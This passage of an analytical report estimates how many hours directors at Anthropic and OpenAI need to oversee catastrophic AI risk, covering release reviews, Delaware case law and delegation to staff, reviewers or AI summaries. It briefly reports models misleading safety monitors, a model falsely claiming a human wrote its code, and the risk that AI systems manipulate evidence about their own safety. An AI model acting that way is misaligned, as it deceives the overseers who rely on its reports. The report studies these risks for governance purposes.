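The hours available are uncertain too. If the member's safety committee takes 120 hours a year, as much as the busiest audit committees, the time for catastrophic risk rises from 71 hours to about 99. If instead 90% of the committee's time goes to catastrophic risk, it rises to about 82. Neither is enough for the 110 hours that Anthropic requires. Of the single changes considered here, only having the member leave their other committee closes the gap.

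### How many releases a year are too many

The number of major releases directors have time for each year is the hours available minus the hours needed for everything else, all divided by the hours one release takes. For core reading at OpenAI, that is (71 − 43) ÷ 4, or seven major releases a year. The table rounds down to whole releases.

| Major releases before hours run out | Summary | Core | Full |
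| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, middle year | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, quiet year for incidents | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Anthropic, member with no other committee | 29 | 15 | 4 |
| OpenAI, middle year | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| OpenAI, quiet year for incidents | 18 | 12 | 7 |
| OpenAI, member with no other committee | 31 | 21 | 13 |

The figure for Anthropic is zero because Risk Reports, policy changes and incidents leave a committee member less than four hours, slightly less than one release takes. This is partly due to the unusual number of policy versions in 2026. With one small change instead of five versions, a member would have time for three releases, still far short of the year's 13.

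An ordinary director at either company runs out of hours before the first release. A committee member at OpenAI runs out at about the release rate assumed for the SSC, so a modest increase in launches would require more hours than the member has. Each extra release takes only four hours, but a member with no spare time has to take them from another committee or a day job, or read less.

### The two weeks before a release

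Yearly totals are a fair measure only if a director can spread the work out. Even 300 hours a year is less than six a week, and the middle figure of 270 is about ten hours every two weeks for all board business. The share of that time for catastrophic risk is 2.7 hours for a safety committee member and less than one for an ordinary director.

An average major release takes four hours at core reading, already more than either has. The long June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have taken longer:

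| Preparing for the June release | Reading | Meetings | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core | 2.7 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Core, with a full day of meetings | 2.7 | 8 | 10.7 |
| Core and alignment chapter | 8.8 | 2.5 | 11.3 |
| Full | 15.8 | 2.5 | 18.3 |
| Full, with a full day of meetings | 15.8 | 8 | 23.8 |

Only the first row fits into ten hours, and it takes half of the time the director has for all board work. A conscientious director would work more that fortnight. Averages don't reflect this flexibility, and the yearly totals show that a member of OpenAI's committee could make up for the extra hours in quieter weeks. But directors may not have planned for those hours. In the survey by Spencer Stuart (2024), 30% said that their board work took more time than they had expected, and 1% said it took less.

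The flexibility also disappears when several matters arrive together. Between April 2 and April 16, 2026, Anthropic issued a new policy version, a revised Roadmap, system cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and an update on alignment risk. Core reading and normal meetings for all five would have taken about 12 hours: 1.4 for the policy, 0.5 for the Roadmap, 4 for Mythos Preview, 3.6 to read the risk update, and 2.5 for Opus 4.7.

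Twelve hours is probably an underestimate. thezvi describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several release cycles, which is a good reason to hold an eight-hour meeting. That meeting would bring the total to more than 17 hours in about two weeks, over six times what a committee member has for catastrophic risk in that period. Anthropic's directors had no formal duty to review either model, so they may have spent far less time.

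This peak is a better reason to send papers early than to add hours. If managers send a draft of the core chapters four weeks before a launch instead of two, the same member has twice as long to find the time. Some test results won't be ready by then because the company will still be testing the final version, but the methods and thresholds usually will be ready.

### Are hours the right thing to measure?

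Hours are arguably a poor measure of oversight, since one director can spend 110 hours on safety papers without asking a difficult question and another can notice the weak point in ten minutes. The experiments on group decisions partly support this, because the groups of Dutch board members that talked for longer did no better. Long study doesn't guarantee understanding either, and even thezvi, who reviews these documents regularly, apologised in advance for any errors of interpretation in the August report.

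The objection is right that a company reporting 150 hours per director hasn't shown that its oversight is good, and a target for hours would probably make meetings longer without improving them. Low numbers are more informative. A director with 21 hours, however clever, can't have read the core of two Risk Reports and also reviewed seven major releases.

Directors can also miss important facts if they don't read a whole document. Most press coverage of the August Risk Report led with Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the most serious disclosure was in the report's fourth section. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic had not run its bioweapon filters on conversations with contractors. Some people would rank the disclosures differently, but a director who had read only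 the coverage would have been unable to compare them.

Having enough time is best treated as a minimum condition for oversight. Comparing the hours needed with the hours available can show that a board is unable to do the work its documents assign to it. How well a board with enough time does that work depends on its members' knowledge, their independence and the quality of the information managers give them.

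### Dividing the reading

A more practical objection is that directors could divide the reading. Each of the five committee members could read one part and explain it to the others. This would save reading time but add meeting time. If the committee spends ten minutes hearing a report on each of the four risk areas, every review takes 40 minutes longer.

The table assumes that every member reads the summary and that the members divide the rest. At Anthropic, the two committee members each read half of the rest of each Risk Report and system card. At OpenAI, each of the five members takes one of the four areas for core reading, so one area has two readers. For full reading, each takes a fifth of the card.

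| Hours a year per director | Everyone reads it all | Divided, with reports | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, core | 110 | 104 | 6 |
| Anthropic, full | 234 | 169 | 66 |
| OpenAI, core | 75 | 73 | 2 |
| OpenAI, full | 95 | 76 | 19 |

Dividing the core of a card among SSC members saves almost no time. A returning reader needs only an hour and a half to read the whole core, and a director who reads only part of it spends most of the time saved explaining that part to colleagues. If each member reads two areas instead of one, so that no area depends on one person, dividing the core saves no time.

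Dividing a full reading saves much more time. The SSC could cover every page of OpenAI's system cards by splitting them among its members, which would take about an hour a year more than core reading. Anthropic's cards are longer and only two people would share them, so even a divided full reading takes far more time than either member has.

The drawback of dividing the reading is that only one director then knows each fact, as in a hidden-profile experiment. Suppose a card contained 20 points worth raising. At the rates in the 1989 study (45% for shared facts and 18% for unshared ones), a committee whose members had all read the card would discuss nine of them, and one whose members had divided it would discuss about four. Directors should do better, because they know who has read what, have the papers in front of them and have set aside time for reports. But a colleague's report is still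 a summary, with the same risk of leaving out important details.

Some conclusions also depend on evidence in another part of the document. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic's first claim about misalignment is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. As thezvi points out, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A director who had read only the later claims could find each of them reasonable without having assessed the assumption they depend on. The problem is worse if a committee of two splits the reading and one member is absent, because nobody at the meeting will have read the absent member's half.

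It would be better for every member to read the core and divide only the rest. At OpenAI, each of five members would read about 1,800 extra words per release, and 20 more minutes of meeting time would be enough to hear what they found. This would add about six hours a year to each member's 75. Every director would still have read the evidence that the release decision mainly rests on, and at least one would have checked the pages that most boards would not read.

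## What directors may leave to others

The estimate of hours needed assumes directors read the catastrophic-risk chapters themselves. They could instead leave most of that reading to colleagues, staff, outside experts or software. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI, gives them a lot of freedom to do so.

Leaving the reading of Risk Reports, policies and system cards to others would save directors only limited time. A safety committee member at Anthropic needs about 110 hours a year, of which this reading takes about 38. At OpenAI, it takes 13 hours out of 75. Meetings, incidents and keeping up with the field take the rest. An Anthropic member who read none of those documents would still need just over 71 hours, slightly more than the 71 available.

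### A merger approved without papers

On Saturday, September 20, 1980, the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, agreed to sell the company after meeting for about two hours. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had called the meeting the day before without telling most of them why. He spoke for 20 minutes about a merger agreement that he had not read and that arrived too late for anyone else to study. The finance chief told the board that $55 a share was at the low end of the fair range. Nobody asked him why or requested his calculations. Van Gorkom signed the agreement, still unread, that evening at a party for the opening of the opera season.

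In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (Horsey, 1985), a majority of the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. Directors must learn all the important information "reasonably available to them" before they decide. The court judged the September decision on what the directors could have known that day, not on what they learned over the next four months. Their experience did not excuse them, although four of the five outside directors were chief executives and the fifth was a former business school dean.

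The main problem with the meeting was that the directors had no papers and asked almost nothing about the price. Its length mattered less, since it was only half an hour shorter than the middle estimate for a major model release. A safety committee that approved a release after only an oral briefing would be in a similar position. It would be in a much better one if it had read a good summary and questioned the staff. Horsey also noted that there was no emergency, and that nobody asked whether the finance department could do a proper study in the 36 hours before the buyer's deadline. A launch date set by the company itself is an even weaker reason to hurry than a buyer's deadline.

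The ruling is less of a threat to directors than it sounds. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, this is the only case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for carelessness. The state then let companies remove such damages through their charters, and most did. A court would probably not impose liability on the same facts today. Because the case concerns a decision by directors, it is more relevant to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release, than to Anthropic's directors, who mostly receive papers after managers have decided.

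### Boards with no system for safety

Delaware courts judge failures of oversight under a different rule, known as *Caremark* after a 1996 case. Directors can be liable if they set up no reporting system at all, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2021) repeats an earlier judge's description of such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. Shareholders must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties. Charter clauses that excuse carelessness don't cover knowing neglect, because it is a breach of loyalty.

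The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker that had a listeria outbreak in 2015. The outbreak killed three people, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. A lower court had dismissed a shareholder's claim as a complaint about how well the company's controls worked, not about whether they existed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the shareholder had alleged that no board committee oversaw food safety. The court found it reasonable to infer that the board had "made no effort" to monitor the safety of the company's only product.

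In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed and killed 189 people. Boeing's board first discussed the crash more than three weeks later, on an optional call. At its two-day meeting in December, it set aside five minutes for a four-page legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February it decided to delay any investigation of its own. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and at the next regular meeting the directors spent about two and a quarter hours on the aircraft. Until then no board committee had been responsible for airplane safety, and the board had no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints.

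These are the shareholders' allegations, which Zurn had to accept as true at that stage. She ruled that they supported both kinds of *Caremark* claim, the missing system and the ignored warning. Mondaq (2021) reports that she treated airplane safety as "mission critical", which called for more rigorous oversight than other subjects. The two sides settled for $237.5 million before trial, according to JD Supra.

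A frontier AI developer's models are its main product, so a court could well treat their safety in the same way. But Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety committees and scheduled reports, so a claim that they had no oversight system would probably fail. A claim that the board ignored warnings is more plausible. The break-in at Hugging Face and the other test incidents of 2026 were clear warnings, and a board that spent five minutes on each would have trouble defending itself.

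The two rulings require directors to have a working system and respond to bad news, but they don't specify how many pages directors must read. They are a poor guide to how much reading would prevent a catastrophe, because they protect the company and its shareholders rather than the public and apply after the damage is done.

### Good-faith reliance on others

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law (*§ 141. Board of directors*) is the main legal support for delegating the reading. Directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on information from the company's officers, employees or board committees. They can also rely on outside experts if they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) calls good faith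 the most important and trickiest condition.

In *Van Gorkom*, the directors argued that they were protected because they had relied on their officers' reports, but Justice Horsey replied that the law protects only "good faith, not blind, reliance". A talk by someone who had not read the agreement didn't count as a report, and the directors would have discovered the problem if they had asked a few questions.

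A safety committee member who reads a careful summary, questions the staff and has no reason to doubt the answers is probably protected under Delaware law. Doing the job at that depth takes about 75 hours a year at Anthropic, including releases, and 63 at OpenAI. The protection weakens once a director has reason to doubt the answers, such as Anthropic's withdrawal of its first explanation for its test incidents. A director who accepted the next explanation without asking what had changed would be relying on it rather blindly.

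The section covers directors and members of board committees. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are neither, so they would have to look for similar protection in the trust's own terms.

### The stricter Australian standard

Australian directors can rely less on others when they approve a company's accounts. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia considered the conduct of the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, who had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors defended themselves by citing the advice of managers and auditors, and the volume and complexity of the papers they were given.

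Justice John Middleton held that the volume of information was no excuse, because a board can control how much it receives and can take more time over it. Directors could seek advice, but they had to read the accounts themselves and compare them with what they already knew about the company. They didn't need to be accountants to notice the mistake. The court later imposed no fines on the outside directors, so the ruling matters mainly for the standard it set.

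The mistaken alignment rating in the executive summary of Anthropic's June card was an error of this sort. A director without technical training could have noticed it, but only by also reading the detailed assessment.

The Australian ruling doesn't bind directors of American companies, and no law requires them to approve a system card as they would approve accounts. At Anthropic, the closest equivalents to accounts are the versions of its safety framework, which the board must approve. Reading all five of the 2026 versions in full would add about five hours to the 110. If both Risk Reports also needed approval, reading them in full would add another three hours. The ruling's standard would take more of the SSC's time, because the SSC can stop releases. Reading the full system card for each of eight releases would add 20 hours a year.

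### Experts on a dedicated committee

A dedicated committee saves the most time for directors who are not on it. They can rely on its work under section 141(e), and Delaware law also lets a board delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee.

If Anthropic's safety and risk committee reported to the full board for half an hour at each of eight meetings, an ordinary director would spend four hours on those reports. The director would also spend about ten hours on the five policy versions, less than one on the summaries of the Risk Reports and six on keeping up with the field. The total is just under the 21 hours available. An ordinary director therefore has enough time, but only if the committee does its job well and handles nearly all of the work on incidents.

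An expert on the committee can read a report faster, but the other members save time only if they defer to the expert. They are then trusting one person's judgement on questions where good researchers disagree, and that person may share the assumptions of the employees who wrote the report. Two experts would be better than one, because the other members could hear them disagree.

Boeing's experience also shows that directors can miss much of their committee's work. After the second crash, its board created a temporary committee on airplane safety, which held 18 fact-finding sessions with experts from inside and outside the company. Zurn notes that one director, a retired admiral, was the only board member present at more than half of them. Assuming two hours a session, attending all 18 would have taken 36 hours, close to the 39 hours estimated for the SSC's 90-day review in 2024.

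### Staff who work for the board

Directors already look for help outside the company. Larcker, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *When Directors Need Direction*, surveyed 79 directors and found that 86% consulted friends and acquaintances about board matters. These informal groups typically had three to five members, most often including directors of unrelated companies. Only 18% of the directors had a paid coach. Informal advice is free and often candid, but Larcker and colleagues warn that advisers can leak secrets or reinforce what a director already believes. A director can't responsibly show a friend an unredacted Risk Report, because it may describe how to get past a safeguard.

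A full-time analyst employed by the board could read every page of Anthropic's 13 system cards, two Risk Reports and five policy versions from 2026, which total roughly 780,000 words. This would take a specialist about 69 hours, or less than two working weeks, and about four weeks at the slower pace assumed for directors. The analyst would have most of the year left for incidents, interviews with staff and following up directors' questions. The reactor committee that advises the US government has its own staff for the same reason.

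If the analyst wrote a 2,000-word memo on each release and directors read it instead of the core of the card, each director would save about an hour per release. If the analyst also settled the simpler technical questions beforehand, directors might spend half an hour less on questions in each major review. Together these changes would save an Anthropic committee member about 19 hours a year and an SSC member about 13. The memo's length and the half hour are assumptions.

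Directors would then depend on the analyst to notice what matters and to report it even when managers would rather they didn't know. Boeing's chief compliance officer reported to both the chief executive and the board's audit committee. Her risk update in December 2018, less than two months after the first crash, did not list product safety as a compliance risk. An analyst whose pay and promotion depend on the chief executive might be no more forthcoming. The committee should hire the analyst, set the analyst's pay and alone have the power to dismiss them, though the analyst would still rely on employees for access to the tests.

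### Outside reviewers

When a Risk Report gets a full external review, Anthropic's current policy is to send it to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and to ask for public comments within 30 days. The review can therefore arrive up to 37 days after the directors receive the report, and even longer after the executives approve it. Directors who wait for the review before reading the report could be more than a month late. If they read the report first, they would still have the review to read, and two reviews a year, at an assumed 14,000 words each, would add about six hours to their work.

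Finishing the outside review before directors study the Risk Report matters more than the review's deadline. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review first, and may later require this. Directors could then read the review and use it to choose which quarter of the report to study. That would take a little over five hours per report instead of eight, saving about six hours a year. The estimate for OpenAI includes no Risk Reports, so this saving doesn't apply to it.

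The trust has a less demanding option, because Anthropic's policy lets it request a review that can be private and limited to part of a report. A trustee who understands the section on biological weapons but not the one on automated research could ask for a short opinion on the second.

Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers fit section 141(e) fairly well. Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and understand how such tests can mislead. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. Anthropic admits that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this work and calls it an experiment.

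Directors who rely on a reviewer trust that the reviewer saw enough. METR's calculation of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's progress shows how useful a good reviewer can be, but METR and Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. Outside review is worth having even when it takes up directors' time, because reviewers find things that directors would miss.

### AI summaries

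*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that many directors already use AI to summarise their papers, often without a formal policy. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that boards mostly use AI for summaries and for tidying up minutes. She also knew a director who had begun to ask questions they would never have asked before. Board Intelligence surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, and 49% of the directors said their board was reviewing which decisions humans should keep. The survey is better evidence of interest in AI than of how well the tools work.

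AI summaries are most likely to mislead a director by leaving out qualifications. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, turned limited findings into broader claims in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of such a claim were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the researchers asked for accuracy.

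Those models are now well out of date, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to summaries written today. But the type of error is still worth watching for. If a summary shortened the June card's description of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "low but not negligible" to "low", it would omit what a director most needs to ask about.

A small error rate can still matter when a document contains many important facts. Suppose a system card has 20 facts that a director should know, and a summary has a 5% chance of omitting or distorting each one. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that the summary omits or distorts at least one. A board could measure the error rate of its own summary tool by listing 20 such facts from a card that its members know well and checking how many the summary reports correctly. The list for the June card might include the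 model's false claim that a human had written its code, and Anthropic's warning that a determined state might steal the model.

Relying on summaries could save a director about 26 hours at Anthropic and eight at OpenAI. Reading a 1,000-word summary of each card's core, and spending 15 minutes checking a few claims against the original, would save about an hour per release. Reading 4,000-word summaries of the Risk Reports, and spending an hour checking each one, would save another 13 hours at Anthropic.

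Directors can also use software in ways that require less trust. An ordinary text comparison can mark the passages that a new card repeats from the last one. If this lets a returning director skip half of the core instead of 30%, it saves about six hours a year at Anthropic, and the director still reads every new sentence in the original. An AI tool that helps directors find the relevant page is also easier to check than one that gives them a summary to read instead.

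Section 141(e) may not cover a summary that a director makes alone with an AI tool. It protects reliance on officers, employees, committees and any other *person* with the right expertise, and Delaware requires directors to be natural persons. If an employee checks an AI summary and presents it to the board, the section probably covers it, but this takes the employee's time.

### When a model summarises evidence about itself

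The easiest tool for an Anthropic director to use is Claude, and for an OpenAI director it is ChatGPT, so either director could end up asking a model to summarise the evidence on its own safety.

Anthropic recognises a version of this problem in its policy. It recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for companies that have reached the threshold for automated AI research, because AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might manipulate the evidence. This is only a recommendation to the industry, but Anthropic has since met the threshold, so its directors have good reason to follow it now.

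Even a summarising model that is not deceptive may leave out an episode if it accepts another model's excuse for it. Mythos 5's reasoning misled some of Anthropic's monitors, and similar reasoning in a transcript could mislead a summarising model.

Using a rival's model would reduce this risk but might mean sending confidential safety evidence to a competitor. A safer choice is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, running on computers the board controls. Such models are usually less capable, but summarising a long document doesn't require the best model available. The board's analyst could also run two models from different developers and read the original wherever their summaries disagree. This would not catch an omission that both models made, so directors should still read the core of the alignment evidence themselves.

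### How far delegation closes the gap

The time savings below are for one committee member doing the core reading. They overlap because a staff memo and an AI summary replace the same pages.

| Method | Anthropic (110 hours) | OpenAI (75 hours) | What directors take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert member | 22 saved, for the expert only | 8 saved, for the expert only | One colleague's technical judgement |
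| Board staff | 19 saved | 13 saved | The analyst's choice of what matters, and independence from managers |
| Outside review that arrives first | 6 saved | None | The reviewer's access and candour |
| Outside review that arrives afterwards | 6 added | None | Less, since directors also read the report |
| AI summaries with spot checks | 26 saved | 8 saved | That the tool keeps bad news and qualifications |

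Board staff alone would reduce an SSC member's workload to about 62 hours, below the 71 available. At Anthropic, a member who used staff memos, skipped the meetings on the six minor releases and received outside reviews first would still need about 80 hours. Replacing those reviews with AI summaries of the Risk Reports would cut the total to about 73, but the member would have read very little of the original evidence. Taking Anthropic's committee members off other committees is still the better remedy, and board staff would help them make better use of the hours this frees.

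### Fewer releases and slower ones

Fewer releases would save directors time without requiring them to rely on anyone new. Anthropic's 13 releases take a committee member about 42 hours at core reading, so halving the number would cut the total from 110 hours to about 89. At OpenAI, four releases instead of eight would cut the total from 75 hours to 59. The saving could disappear if the company made larger changes to each model. Four releases that each needed an eight-hour meeting would take an SSC member longer than eight ordinary ones.

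Slower releases give directors more days to do their work but don't reduce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The yearly total would stay at 110 hours unless the wait also led to fewer models.

The extra days would still ease the rush before a decision. A committee member has 2.7 hours for catastrophic risk in two weeks, almost 12 in 60 days and about 17.5 in 90. Reading the core of the long June card and attending a full day of meetings takes 10.7 hours, which would fit into 60 days if nothing else came up. Reading the full card and attending normal meetings takes 18.3 hours, slightly more than a member has in 90 days. If several long waits overlapped, though, the same hours would have to be split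 among more than one model.

Amodei's wait would apply to using a model inside the company. Anthropic can take up to 30 days to publish its analysis of a riskier internal model. If the wait began when the company identified the risk, directors would have 30 to 60 days left to read the analysis. An outside review on the usual 30-day schedule would leave them at most 30 days, and possibly none. The current policy doesn't require managers to send the analysis to the board, so the board would have to require it.
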